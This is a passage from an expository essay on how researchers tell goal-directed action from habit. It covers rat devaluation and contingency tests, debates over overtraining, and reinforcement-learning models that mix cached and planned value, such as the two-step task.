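Rats' choices can follow gains in an outcome's value as well as losses. In further experiments, thirsty rats performed several actions for drinks that differed only in a minor flavour. They later favoured the actions whose flavour had meanwhile been paired with sucrose.

### When a goal-directed action seems to fail

A rat can fail the desire test because the experimenter has not changed what the rat wants. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a researcher who trains hungry rats to work for sucrose solution and then makes them thirsty. Thirst changes the rats' behaviour only if they have previously consumed sucrose solution and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who assumed that thirst alone would change how much the rats want the solution would wrongly conclude that they were not acting for the sucrose.

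The same happens with hunger. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for food pellets and then reduced their hunger. This had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets when they were not hungry. Balleine had earlier found that rats trained while full did not press more when they became hungry unless they had tried the food while hungry.

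Rats apparently have to learn what a food is worth to them in each bodily state, and they act on that learned value. "Desire" in the desire test therefore refers to the learned value rather than to physical need. A full rat can still value the pellets as it did when it was hungry, so its pressing may be goal-directed but based on an outdated value. To avoid wrongly concluding that such pressing isn't goal-directed, experimenters can check whether the animal still consumes the food. If they change the animal's hunger or thirst, they must also make sure that it has tried the food in the new state.

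Heyes and Dickinson accept that errors of this kind are likely and that no single experiment is decisive. They value their tests for practical reasons and do not claim that they are logically conclusive. But they think researchers can be too cautious, because someone who always blames a negative result on the manipulation will never give up the idea that the animal acted for a goal.

### Overtraining and the presses that remain

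Adams tested in 1982 whether practice makes an action less sensitive to its outcome. After the food was devalued, rats that had earned it with 100 presses pressed less, but rats that had earned it with 500 presses pressed about as much as rats whose food had kept its value. This is the classic evidence that repetition turns a goal-directed action into a habit.

In 1985 Dickinson proposed that a rat's pressing is sensitive to its outcome when the rat experiences a correlation between pressing and food, regardless of the amount of training. While a rat is learning, it presses more at some times than at others and gets more or less food accordingly, so it experiences the correlation. After long training it presses steadily and no longer experiences it. Dickinson supported this explanation with evidence that even limited training favours insensitivity to the outcome if pressing and food are only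 weakly correlated. The correlation is typically weak on interval schedules, where food becomes available after a certain time and the next press collects it, so pressing faster earns little extra. On ratio schedules, food comes after a certain number of presses, so pressing twice as fast earns about twice as much. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) develops the idea into a formal model.

Later results are less consistent. Garr and colleagues (2021) trained rats for 30 daily sessions on ratio schedules that required an average of 20 or 25 presses for a pellet, with at most 50 pellets in a session. A rat could make 30,000 presses or more, at least sixty times as many as in Adams's overtrained group, yet the rats' pressing remained sensitive to devaluation. This counts heavily against the view that repetition alone creates insensitivity. Dickinson's explanation can accommodate the result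 if the rats still experienced the correlation. It fits less well with a 2014 experiment by Corbit, Chieng and Balleine, in which rats were still sensitive to the outcome after 16 sessions on an interval schedule. Eder and Dignath conclude that researchers still have a poor understanding of which conditions produce habits.

In the experiments by Adams and Dickinson, rats that passed the devaluation test pressed less for the food that had made them ill, but they did not stop. Dickinson took the remaining presses as a sign of habit. In his view, lever pressing has two sources, one that depends on the food's value and disappears with it, and another that continues. *Actions and Habits* (2018), a later statement of this dual-system theory, describes the effects of the two systems on behaviour as additive.

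Eder and Dignath are more cautious about the residual presses, for two reasons. The rats may have been checking whether the lever still delivered nothing, and animals often do respond vigorously for a while when a familiar reward stops. The devaluation may also have been incomplete, so that the food was still worth a little effort. An experimenter can examine this by offering the food as a reward again after the test. If the rats will not work for it, the food had probably lost its value, but they may still have been checking the lever.

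Anything in a test chamber that reminds a rat of food might also keep it pressing, without a direct link between the lever and the press. Support for this comes from an experiment by Holland (2004), which Eder and Dignath also describe. Hungry rats learned that one signal predicted sucrose and another predicted food pellets. In separate sessions, they pulled a chain for one of these foods and pressed a lever for the other. In a later test, each signal increased the action that had earned the food it predicted. After Holland paired one food with a toxin, the rats worked less for that food overall, but its signal still increased the action that had earned it.

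A link between stimulus and response cannot explain Holland's result, because the signal had never accompanied the action. The signal probably brought the food to mind, and the thought of the food activated the action. Eder and Dignath compare this with ideomotor effects. But the rats no longer wanted the food. If ideomotor selection works this way, an expected outcome can select an action whether or not the agent values that outcome, so evidence for Hommel's mechanism is not by itself evidence that an action passes the desire test.

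### Does the animal know that the action works?

Devaluation alone also cannot establish the belief. Suppose an animal approaches a food bowl because animals tend to approach whatever predicts food. If the food becomes disgusting, the bowl predicts something disgusting and the animal stays away. Its approach depended on the food's value, but it need not have known that approaching was a way to get fed. According to *Actions and Habits*, an action therefore meets the belief test only if the change in value affects the action through the relation between action and outcome.

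One way to test this is to train a rat to perform two actions on the same object, such as pushing a pole left for one food and right for another. The pole predicts both foods equally, so if devaluing one food makes the pole less attractive, it should reduce pushing in both directions equally. If the rat avoids pushing left after the food for that action is devalued, but still pushes right, it must have learned something about what each movement brings.

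The more direct check is contingency degradation, in which the experimenter leaves the food as attractive as it was and removes the advantage of acting. A simple measure of that advantage is the probability of the outcome if the animal acts, minus its probability if the animal doesn't:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{food} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{food} \mid \text{no press})$$

If a rat receives food in 5 per cent of the seconds in which it presses and never otherwise, the difference between the probability of food with and without a press is 0.05. The experimenter can reduce this difference to zero by also delivering food in 5 per cent of the seconds without a press. A rat that presses because pressing brings food should then press less. If each reward strengthened the tendency to press, the rat would have no obvious reason to stop, because food still follows pressing as often as before.

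Pressing could also fall because the free food fills the rat up or because eating it takes time. Using two actions with two foods again helps to rule out these explanations. If the rat knows which action brings which food, free sucrose should reduce pressing for sucrose more than pressing for pellets.

Shea and colleagues mention a different kind of evidence, from a maze experiment by Blodgett (1929). Rats normally need several trials to learn the direct way to food in a maze. Blodgett's rats had already explored the maze without any reward, and they went straight to the food on their first run after finding it. They had learned where each turning led before that knowledge was useful, so rewards cannot have trained them to make the correct turns.

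Experimenters can also make the action counterproductive, rather than just removing its advantage. On an omission schedule, food comes only if the animal refrains from responding. Hershberger tested chicks this way with a food bowl that moved away twice as fast as the chick ran towards it and came closer when the chick walked away. The chicks kept running at the bowl. Allen and Bekoff replied that the chicks might still have believed that approaching worked, because they reached the food about 30 per cent of the time.

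Heyes and Dickinson answer with the example of a pigeon that had come to peck at a small visual stimulus that always preceded food. On the omission schedule, each peck cancelled the food, so the stimulus stopped predicting food and the pigeon eventually stopped pecking. Food then followed the stimulus again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson report that such cycles can often continue indefinitely.

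Trials on which the pigeon was fed for holding back restored its pecking, even though they gave it repeated evidence that holding back worked. If it had believed that pecking brought the food, it should instead have become more confident after trials on which it pecked and was fed. The return of pecking is stronger evidence against that belief than mere persistence would be, since an animal with a long history of success might reasonably take a while to accept that its action has begun to backfire.

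Contingency degradation also makes the drive to the office harder to classify. The drive passes the belief test only if the turn depended on the driver's knowledge of where the road led, and having that knowledge doesn't show that it did. If the driver had heard the night before that the road no longer reached the office and had still turned into it that morning, the drive would fail the belief test as well.

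### What a partial pass is evidence for

The two tests give four combinations. The cases below are partly constructed, because experimenters seldom apply both tests to the same behaviour.

| | Passes the desire test | Fails the desire test |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the belief test** | A lightly trained rat presses less once sucrose has made it ill, and also when sucrose comes just as often without pressing. | A host who has gone off coffee still brews it for guests, but stops on learning that the machine now produces only hot water. |
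| **Fails the belief test** | A hungry chick runs at a food bowl even though running drives it away, and loses interest in the bowl once it is full. | An overtrained rat keeps pressing for sucrose that has made it ill, and also when sucrose comes just as often without pressing. |

The chick's behaviour shows that food matters to it. A researcher can reasonably conclude that the chick responds to the bowl as a sign of something it currently wants, and predict that hunger will strengthen the response. But the researcher would not be justified in concluding that the chick runs in order to get food, or in expecting it to choose another movement when running fails.

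The host, however, knows what the machine produces and acts on that knowledge, so a researcher can expect them to switch to another machine if this one breaks. The result does rule out that they brew coffee because they feel like drinking it. Since they would stop if no coffee came out, coffee must still be of some use to them. The researcher changed the host's own taste for coffee but not its value as hospitality. When an agent passes the test for belief but fails the test for desire, the researcher therefore has good reason to suspect that they have overlooked a second source of the outcome's value.

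The overtrained rat's two failures may have one cause. If Dickinson is right that this rat has lost track of the relation between pressing and food, it can dislike the sucrose and still press because it no longer connects pressing with sucrose. It would then fail the desire test because it lacks the belief that pressing produces food. A devaluation test alone cannot distinguish this rat from one that knows what the lever does and presses for some other reason.

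Explaining an action as a habit can also be circular. According to *The Role of Habits in Self-Control* (2016), many researchers treat insensitivity to rewards and goals as a defining feature of habits. If "habit" means only that an action persists after its outcome is devalued, habit cannot explain why it persists. Adams's comparison avoids this problem because he varied the amount of practice and measured sensitivity separately, but calling a rat's residual presses habitual without such a manipulation is still circular.

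### The sated smoker

Hommel and Wiers accept the belief test, since nobody can intend an effect without knowing how their action relates to it. They reject the desire test, at least for people, because people act from many overlapping motives, including company, obedience, power and novelty. Someone who still acts as if to get a reward after having had enough of it may therefore be pursuing another goal, but researchers who apply the test assume that person is not pursuing a goal at all.

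Their example is smoking. Taking a cigarette out of the packet requires a series of movements, each with a small goal, such as closing the fingers to the right distance. The complete act may also support the smoker's image of himself as an "urban cowboy" and confirm that he belongs to a group. A smoker who has had enough nicotine no longer needs that reward but still gets the others, so he may well light another cigarette. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Control in Smokers* (Luijten, Gillan and colleagues, 2019) found no difference in goal-directed control between smokers and non-smokers, so a general weakness in that control may not explain this behaviour.

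A defender of the desire test can reply that, as with the drive to the office, the result applies only to the outcome the researcher chose. If the smoker continues after satiation, his smoking does not currently depend on the value of nicotine. It may still depend on company or self-image, and the researcher can test each separately, for instance by seeing whether he still smokes when alone. On this reply, the fault Hommel and Wiers found is in a common conclusion from the test rather than the test itself.

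Eder and Dignath similarly distinguish immediate outcomes from more distant ones. They imagine Tom, who drinks a beer after work every evening out of routine, not because he likes the taste. If his wife buys the wrong brand and he drinks it anyway, his drinking is insensitive to its immediate outcome. But the beer is part of a relaxed evening, which he does want. Eder and Dignath call an action goal-independent only with respect to its immediate outcome, so Tom's drinking can be a habit in their sense and still serve one of his goals.

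The reply succeeds, but it makes a failure on the desire test much less informative than a pass. If an animal presses less when its food loses value, the food's value was one of its reasons for pressing. If it presses just as much, the researcher has ruled out only that reason, and there may be many others. To conclude that the pressing is "not goal-directed" or "habitual", the researcher needs grounds for thinking that the animal had no other reasons. It is fairly safe to assume that food is the main reason when a hungry rat is in a bare chamber with one lever, but it isn't safe to assume a single main reason when someone is smoking among friends.

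Other motives can also hide a real dependence on the outcome. In the illustrative formula for competing actions, suppose that smoking meets four of a person's criteria, one of them nicotine, and not smoking meets one. At gain 1, the person smokes about 95 per cent of the time. Satiation with nicotine removes one point from smoking, and the figure falls only to 88 per cent, a change that a small experiment could easily miss. If the person instead chooses between an ordinary cigarette and a nicotine-free one that meets the other three criteria equally well, they take the ordinary one 73 per cent of the time before satiation and 50 per cent afterwards. The change is larger because the motives that both options serve cancel out. Colwill and Rescorla gained the same advantage by giving each rat two actions. This design answers much of the objection wherever an experimenter can find two options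 that differ in a single outcome.

Hommel and Wiers also argue that even the least motivated action is useful, because the agent learns from it whether the world still behaves as expected. People monitor effects of their actions that are irrelevant to the task, and their brains respond to an unexpected effect much as they do to an error. If gaining information is rewarding in itself, no experimenter can satiate every motive. This fits the suggestion that a rat's residual presses are a way of checking the lever. But a motive present in every action cannot explain why rats with 500 rewarded presses responded differently from rats with 100, unless longer training also makes rats more curious about the missing food. It might, in which case the extra presses should come early in the test and become less frequent as the rat grows less uncertain.

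Defenders of two systems also cite evidence from the brain. Damage to the prelimbic area of a rat's frontal cortex makes lever pressing insensitive to the value of the food, while damage to the neighbouring infralimbic area can keep pressing sensitive after training that would normally have made it a habit. Hommel and Wiers reply that the brain is unlikely to store information about different motives in one place, so an action can involve different regions depending on which motive is strongest. On this account, some motive other than food keeps an overtrained rat pressing, and infralimbic damage weakens that motive. The obvious candidate in their theory is ease, which increases with practice. An experimenter could apply the desire test to ease by making the lever stiffer, which should reduce pressing more in an overtrained rat than in a lightly trained one.

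## Models in which habit and planning produce one action together

Rats that no longer want a food often keep pressing a lever for it, but less than before. A test with only two possible results can't show how much of their pressing still depends on the food. Many models from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents can learn from reward, can express this dependence as a matter of degree. In these models, each action has two values, one that summarises past rewards and one that forecasts what the action would bring now, and the agent chooses by some combination of the two.

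### Cached and planned value

An agent can keep a running estimate of how well an action has paid off. After each attempt, it compares the reward with the estimate and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference:

$$Q_{\text{cached}}(a) \leftarrow Q_{\text{cached}}(a) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q_{\text{cached}}(a)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and the learning rate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the cached value of a lever press rises from 0 to 0.1 after the first reward, to 0.19 after the second, and to more than 0.99 after the fiftieth. In tasks with several steps, the prediction error also includes discounted future rewards, as *Of goals and habits* explains.

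This number contains no record of the food that produced it, so devaluing the food elsewhere leaves it unchanged.

To compute a planned value, the agent needs to know what the action leads to and what each result is currently worth:

$$Q_{\text{planned}}(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,V(s)$$

$P(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to result $s$, and $V(s)$ is the current value of that result. If pressing a lever always brings sucrose and sucrose is worth 1, the planned value of pressing is 1. If sucrose becomes worthless, the planned value is 0 the next time the agent calculates it, even if the agent has not pressed the lever since.

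Planning takes more effort than habit because the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. A commuter with two options at each of ten junctions would have to compare 1,024 routes, whereas one who relied on cached values would compare only two numbers at each junction.

The simplest way to combine the values is a weighted average:

$$Q(a) = w\,Q_{\text{planned}}(a) + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{cached}}(a)$$

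An agent with $w = 1$ relies entirely on planning, and one with $w = 0$ relies entirely on its record of past rewards.

### A small difference that changes the test result

Suppose pressing a lever has a planned value and a cached value of 1, resting has a value of 0.4 for both, and the agent always takes the option with the higher combined value. The agent presses whatever its $w$. An experimenter then devalues the food while the lever is absent, which reduces the planned value of pressing to 0 but leaves the cached value at 1. Pressing is now worth $1 - w$, so the agent keeps pressing as long as $w$ is below 0.6.

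| | Agent with w = 0.55 | Agent with w = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of pressing before devaluation | 1 | 1 |
| Value of pressing after devaluation | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Value of resting | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Choice after devaluation | press | rest |
| Chance of pressing before devaluation, if choices are noisy | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of pressing after devaluation, if choices are noisy | 56% | 44% |

Devaluation has no effect on the first agent's behaviour but stops the second agent's altogether. A researcher would call the first agent habitual and the second goal-directed, although their reliance on planning differs by only a tenth. The "habitual" agent even gives more weight to planning than to past rewards.

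The cut-off also depends on the value of the alternative. If resting is worth 0.5, both agents stop pressing, and if it is worth 0.3, neither does. A researcher could therefore move an agent from one class to the other by giving it something better to do, without changing how it values anything else.

In the last two rows of the table, the agents choose by the exponential formula used earlier for grasping a cup, with the gain set at 5. Both now press far less after devaluation, and their behaviour is about as similar as the agents themselves are. Real animals behave more like this, and experimenters usually compare rates of pressing between groups. Although the animals' behaviour then has no sharp cut-off, the analysis still introduces one, because a group passes only if the difference is large enough for the experiment to detect.

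Whether an agent passes can also depend on how many choices it has already made in the test. Each press without food gives a reward of 0, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the cached value falls to 0.9 after one press and 0.81 after two. For the agent at 0.55, pressing is then worth about 0.36, less than resting. This agent fails the test on its first two choices and passes on its third.

Some agents would pass the devaluation test without planning. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* develops an account in which an agent stores, for each action, how much it expects to encounter each later state. The agent then multiplies these expectations by the states' current values. Such an agent presses less as soon as the food loses value, but it looks up where pressing leads instead of working it out. If someone rearranged a familiar maze, the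 agent's expectations would stay wrong until it had explored the new layout. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that an agent uses the outcome's current value, but weaker evidence that it plans step by step.

### The two-step task

Devaluing a food gives the researcher only one measurement. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011) designed a task that in effect revalues outcomes on every trial, so that they could estimate $w$ for each person.

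Seventeen people each played 201 trials for money. Each trial began with a choice between two Tibetan characters, which meant nothing to the participants. Each character led to its own coloured screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other character's screen 30 per cent of the time. Participants knew that each character led mainly to one screen, but had to find out which. The screen then offered a choice between two options, each with its own chance of paying out. These chances drifted slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so participants had to keep learning.

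Trials in which someone chooses a character, lands on the less likely screen and wins help distinguish planning from reliance on cached value. Suppose character A usually leads to the blue screen and B to the pink one. A participant chooses A, lands on pink and wins, which raises their estimate of the best pink option's value from 0.5 to 0.6. A planner works out that this adds 0.07 to the value of B, which leads to pink 70 per cent of the time, but only 0.03 to the value of A. The win therefore makes a planner more inclined to switch to B. Someone who relies on cached value credits the win to A, which they chose, and becomes more inclined to choose A again. After the usual transition, both strategies favour repeating a choice that led to a win.

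The participants used both caching and planning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as caching predicts, but the size of this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as planning predicts. Of the 17 participants, 14 reliably showed the effect of reward, 10 reliably showed its dependence on the transition, and 7 showed both. When Daw and colleagues fitted the weighted average to each person's choices, the median $w$ was 0.39, and the middle half of participants fell between 0.29 and 0.59. The mixture also explained the choices better than either value alone. But people seemed to differ in strategy as well as in $w$. The analysis suggested that the mixture best described about 48 per cent of the population and pure caching about 18 per cent.

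Brain scans led Daw and colleagues to conclude that the cached system may not be separate from planning. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that many researchers associate with prediction errors for cached values, also reflected planned values. On the right side of the brain, it did so more strongly in people whose choices depended more on planning. One possibility they raise is that forecasts from planning help train the cached system, so that a person can later do what planning once recommended without planning again. Cached values would then partly store the results of earlier planning toward a goal, and a low $w$ would understate how much the person's goals had shaped the choice.

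### Does the weight measure a real mixture?

The two-step task has become a standard measure, but the evidence that people mix two strategies in it is less solid than the number of studies suggests. In the supplement to their article, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) fitted three models to the choices of 197 people in the original task. A mixture of caching and planning explained the choices only slightly better than pure caching, which did slightly better than pure planning. Two common measures that penalise the mixture for its extra parameter disagreed about which model was best. AIC favoured the mixture, while BIC, which penalises the parameter more heavily, favoured pure caching. In a new version of the task that Kool and colleagues designed, both measures favoured the mixture.

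Feher da Silva and Hare raised a more basic objection in *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task* (posted in 2019 and published under a slightly different title in 2020). They argue that many participants plan, but with a mistaken idea of how the task works, and that this can look like caching.

*Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) reports simulations in which the standard analysis classified two kinds of agent as mixtures of caching and planning, although neither cached anything. The first kind planned correctly except that it learned more from common transitions than from rare ones. A win after a common transition made these agents much more likely to repeat their choice, and a win after a rare one made them only slightly less likely to. On average, winning encouraged repetition, which is the usual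 sign of caching. The second kind wrongly believed that one of the first two symbols was unlucky and halved the value of the options that came after it.

Feher da Silva and Hare then gave people the same task with a story in place of abstract instructions. One version was about magic carpets and the other about spaceships, and each gave a reason why travellers sometimes ended up in the wrong place. The probabilities were the same as in the original task.

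| Version of the task | Median w | Middle half of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Original study by Daw and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Replication by Kool and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
| Magic carpet story | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| Spaceship story | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

A stored record of past rewards should not depend much on whether someone has heard a story about carpets, so the difference suggests that many people in the earlier studies had misunderstood the task. But the two story groups contained only 45 people in total. A later replication with 59 people used the magic carpet story and still found a mixture, even after excluding those who had failed questions about the instructions. In another group of 59, each option always appeared on the same side of the screen, and a win had a somewhat larger effect on whether people repeated a choice. This would be expected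 if part of the effect were a learned link between a stimulus and a movement, although the estimate of $w$ hardly changed.

More recent estimates have not settled the matter. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* reports a mean $w$ of 0.63 in people with alcohol use disorder, with no significant relation between $w$ and the severity of the disorder. The study also includes a common check of whether the analysis can recover a known $w$ from simulated participants. The correlation between true and recovered values was a respectable 0.82. But because the simulated participants really are mixtures, this check can't show whether the analysis would also find a mixture in people who plan with the wrong idea of the task, the possibility Feher da Silva and Hare tested.

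There is better evidence that $w$ reflects something in the brain. Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012), in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, raised people's dopamine levels and found that their choices shifted towards planning. But a drug that only helped people keep the task's structure in mind might have the same effect.

Even if people use two strategies, it is doubtful that $1 - w$ measures habit. One would expect habits to grow with practice, but *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* reports that training on the two-step task left the balance much as it was. Daw and colleagues likewise found no drift towards habit within their experiment, though they had not expected one, since changing payoffs should keep planning useful. So these results show only that the task may be a poor place to observe a habit forming,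 not that cached values have nothing to do with habit.

A single weight also doesn't show which influence has changed. Suppose planned value affects someone's choices with a strength of 3 and cached value with a strength of 2, so that $w$ is 0.6. If the strength of planned value falls to 1, $w$ drops to 0.33. It also drops to 0.33 if planned value stays at 3 and cached value rises to 6. The first change makes the person less goal-directed in an obvious sense, but the second leaves their planning intact and only increases the influence of cached value. The model in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* avoids this problem by estimating the two strengths separately, along with a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of reward.

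### Taking turns or blending

The models so far assume that the two values blend within each choice. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed something closer to competition, in which the brain relies more on the system whose values are less uncertain. A cached value is a poor guide after two or three rewards but becomes dependable after hundreds of similar ones, so control should pass from planning to caching as an action becomes familiar. If the payoffs keep changing, the cached value stays unreliable and planning keeps its influence. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn to regulate their strategy in a two-stage task, and concluded that the demands of the environment guide the balance between planning and caching.

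If the more certain system takes over entirely, each action is wholly goal-directed or wholly habitual, and only the agent's behaviour over time is mixed. If uncertainty only shifts the weight $w$, each action is still a blend of the two, and the theory accounts for the weight.

Fitted models can make either assumption. In *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning*, a paper on learning in mazes, both systems learn all the time, but only one produces any given choice. The weight is then the probability that a particular system produced the choice.

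The lever example shows how an experimenter could distinguish an agent that blends its values from one that takes turns between habit and planning. After devaluation, the blending agent, with a $w$ of 0.55, presses every time. The agent that takes turns, with planning in charge 55 per cent of the time, presses on the other 45 per cent. If the value of resting then rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the blending agent stops pressing, because its blended value for pressing is only 0.45. The agent that takes turns still presses 45 per cent of the time, because pressing still has the higher cached value, at 1, and resting still has the higher planned value. Noise would make this difference less clear, but a blending agent should respond to small changes in the value of the alternative that don't affect an agent that takes turns.

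The two versions differ on why the driver ended up at the office. If control had passed to the cached system at the junction, the turn was habitual, however much planning preceded it. If the values were blended, the plan to reach the shops still lowered the value of the turn, but not enough to prevent it.

### Two systems that add up

In *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, Perez and Dickinson (2019) also have two systems acting at once, but the systems' contributions add up, so one can grow without the other shrinking. The habit system depends on how often food closely follows a press. The goal-directed system depends on the correlation between pressing and food, which Dickinson had already used to explain the effects of overtraining. In the model, the animal divides recent time into short samples, remembers a limited number of them, and compares how many presses and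 rewards each contained.

Their main reason for using this correlation is a 1983 experiment in which Dickinson and colleagues matched rats in pairs. One rat in each pair was on an interval schedule and the other on a ratio schedule, and a press was equally likely to bring food for both. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats on the ratio schedule. The same happened when the experimenters matched how much food the rats earned per minute. The first result is hard to explain with planned value as defined above, which depends on the probability that a press brings food, because that probability was the same for both groups. A defender of this definition could reply that the schedules changed the weight on planning, but would then have to explain why.

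If the two systems' contributions add, a lightly trained rat might make 12 presses a minute, 6 from the goal-directed system and 6 from the habit system. Devaluation would remove the goal-directed contribution and halve the rat's pressing. After long training on an interval schedule, the goal-directed contribution might have faded to 0 and the habit contribution grown to 12. The rat would still press 12 times a minute, but devaluation would no longer reduce its pressing.

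On this theory, if both systems raise the rat's tendency to press at every moment, both contribute to every press. One can therefore say how much of the pressing is goal-directed, but not which presses are. For the lightly trained rat, half the presses, or six a minute, depend on the value of the food, but nobody could pick them out.

### Habits as sequences that a goal sets off

In all these models, habit and planning compete for, or contribute to, the same choice. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, instead give them different roles. They propose that practice joins actions that regularly follow one another into a single unit. The agent chooses the unit for its final outcome, then carries out the steps without further decisions. It still uses feedback to carry out each movement, but it doesn't use the result of one step to choose the next.

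This reduces planning, but it can also make an agent continue a series of actions after reaching its goal. Dezfouli and colleagues quote someone who meant to take off only their shoes but took off their socks as well. In another of their examples, a monkey that had learned to press a series of buttons finished the series even when the reward arrived halfway through.

Action sequences could explain what looks like caching in the two-step task. Suppose someone chooses character A and decides at the same moment to press left on whatever screen follows. They land on the less likely screen, press left and win. The win raises the value of "A, then left" as a whole, so they choose A again, even though they never stored a separate value for A.

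To check this, Dezfouli and colleagues had 15 people play 270 trials of a similar task. If participants were carrying out their two choices as a single sequence, they should sometimes repeat the second choice even on a screen where it made no sense. They did so after winning trials, but only when they had also repeated their first choice, so they had not simply come to prefer pressing left. This is the best evidence for the theory, because cached values give no reason to expect this pattern.

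The same idea could explain why overtrained rats become insensitive to devaluation. A rat presses the lever, goes to the food tray, eats and returns to the lever. After enough repetitions, going to the tray and returning to press may become one unit. The food now falls inside the unit, so the rat doesn't notice a loss in its value when choosing the unit as a whole. When rats have two levers to choose from, the step after the tray varies, so no unit should form. This fits the finding that such rats stay sensitive to devaluation. However, Perez and Dickinson's theory and arbitration by uncertainty also account for that finding.

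Dezfouli and colleagues also predicted that the units would break up once food stopped arriving, because saving time is worth less when there is nothing to earn. They trained 20 rats for about 450 rewards each, then made half of them ill after they drank the sucrose they had worked for. In a test without sucrose, the two groups pressed equally in the first five minutes, but the rats with an aversion to sucrose pressed less in the last five. Their pressing had looked habitual, but it became sensitive to the value of its outcome without further training.

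This result fits the theory, but the weighted average can produce a similar result. The agent at 0.55 also presses at first and stops once a few unrewarded presses have lowered the cached value. An agent whose food kept its value would press for longer, provided it was slow to conclude that the lever no longer worked. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of food may have made the situation seem new or unstable to the rats.

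On this theory, starting the sequence is goal-directed, but the steps within it are not separately goal-directed. The trip to the shops and the trip to work both begin with setting off in the car. If the driver's first few actions triggered the well-practised sequence for driving to work, the turn towards the office was just the next step in it. The driver chose to go somewhere and steered with care, but did not decide at the junction to go to the office.

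### Habit as the starting point for planning

Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, use one network to produce both kinds of behaviour. Its actions depend on a variable they call the "intention". When the agent has no particular goal, it draws the intention from a fixed distribution, the prior, and the result is habitual behaviour that past reward has shaped. When it has a goal, it searches for an intention that it predicts will lead there. The search minimises

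$$\text{free energy} = \text{prediction error} + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z^{\text{post}})\,\|\,p(z^{\text{prior}})\big)$$

The prediction error measures how far the expected observations are from the goal. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution of intentions ($z^{\text{post}}$) departs from the habitual one ($z^{\text{prior}}$). This term penalises departures from habit, so the agent departs only as far as the goal makes it worthwhile. Han and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot, which first learned by trial and error and then used planning to reach goals it had not trained for. The simulations show that the scheme can work, but they do not show that brains use it.

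A simpler calculation shows how a prior affects a choice. Suppose an agent's habit is to press the lever 95 per cent of the time, or odds of 19 to 1. After devaluation, planning favours resting by 0.4, which at a gain of 5 divides the odds by about 7.4. The agent still presses about 72 per cent of the time. Without the habit, the odds would start at even, and the same division would leave the agent pressing about 12 per cent of the time.

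When habit and planning produce an action together, a departure from habit is a sign that a goal had an influence, but the lack of a departure doesn't show that the goal had none. The driver who manages to turn off towards the shops clearly departs from habit. On an ordinary working day, the driver would plan to take the habitual road anyway, so there is almost no departure. If we measured the goal-directed part of an action by its departure from habit, the drive to work would hardly count as goal-directed, even if the driver would have gone elsewhere on hearing that the office was closed.

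This model is closer than the others to the single mechanism that Hommel and Wiers propose, because the same network turns every intention into movement. But it keeps one of the distinctions they want to drop, since only some intentions depend on a goal.

### Repetition without reward

A habit could also form without storing any value. In Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), *Habits without Values*, performing an action directly strengthens the tendency to perform it again. A simple rule of this kind looks like the one for cached value, but with the action itself in place of the reward:

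$$H(a) \leftarrow H(a) + \alpha_H\,[\,c(a) - H(a)\,]$$

Here $c(a)$ is 1 if the agent has just performed the action and 0 if it did something else. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that this is closer than cached value to how William James, Thorndike and later researchers described habit. They think the usual equation of habit with cached value is hard to reconcile with the idea that repeating an action is enough to make it a habit, whether or not it was rewarded.

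The two rules make different predictions once rewards stop. After ten unrewarded presses at a learning rate of 0.1, a cached value of 1 has fallen to 0.35. Habit strength does not fall, because the agent has performed the action ten more times. The habit weakens only after something else, such as a plan to do something better, gets the agent to act differently. Shenhav told The Brown Daily Herald that if habits were mainly a matter of value, learning that an outcome is no longer worth having should be enough to change them (*Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward*, 2019). If they depend on repetition, the person also has to practise doing something else.

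The evidence in the 2019 paper comes from computer simulations, which can show that repetition could be sufficient but not that it is what happens in animals. The two-step task provides some support in people, since Daw and colleagues found that participants tended to repeat their first choice regardless of the reward or transition on the previous trial. But Lewin's null results are hard to explain if repeating a response always strengthens it.

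On this account, only the planned part of an action is goal-directed, but the habitual part comes from earlier choices that were goal-directed. The driver took the road to the office hundreds of times because they wanted to go to the office, and the habit of taking it remains when they no longer want to go there.

This model is hard to distinguish from the account by Hommel and Wiers. In the illustrative formula for competing actions, habit strength and a selection criterion such as "familiar" would raise a familiar action's score in the same way. A researcher who has only the driver's choices as evidence cannot use any value of $w$ to determine whether the driver took the old road because they had taken it so often or because they like familiar roads. An experimenter would have to change how much familiarity is worth to the driver, for instance by paying them for every new route, and see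 whether their tendency to take the old road weakens at once or only after they have practised the new ones.

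## Whether human habits and automatic responses depend on goals

Psychologists also disagree about whether human habits in general depend on goals, and since 2020 three groups have argued about it in print.

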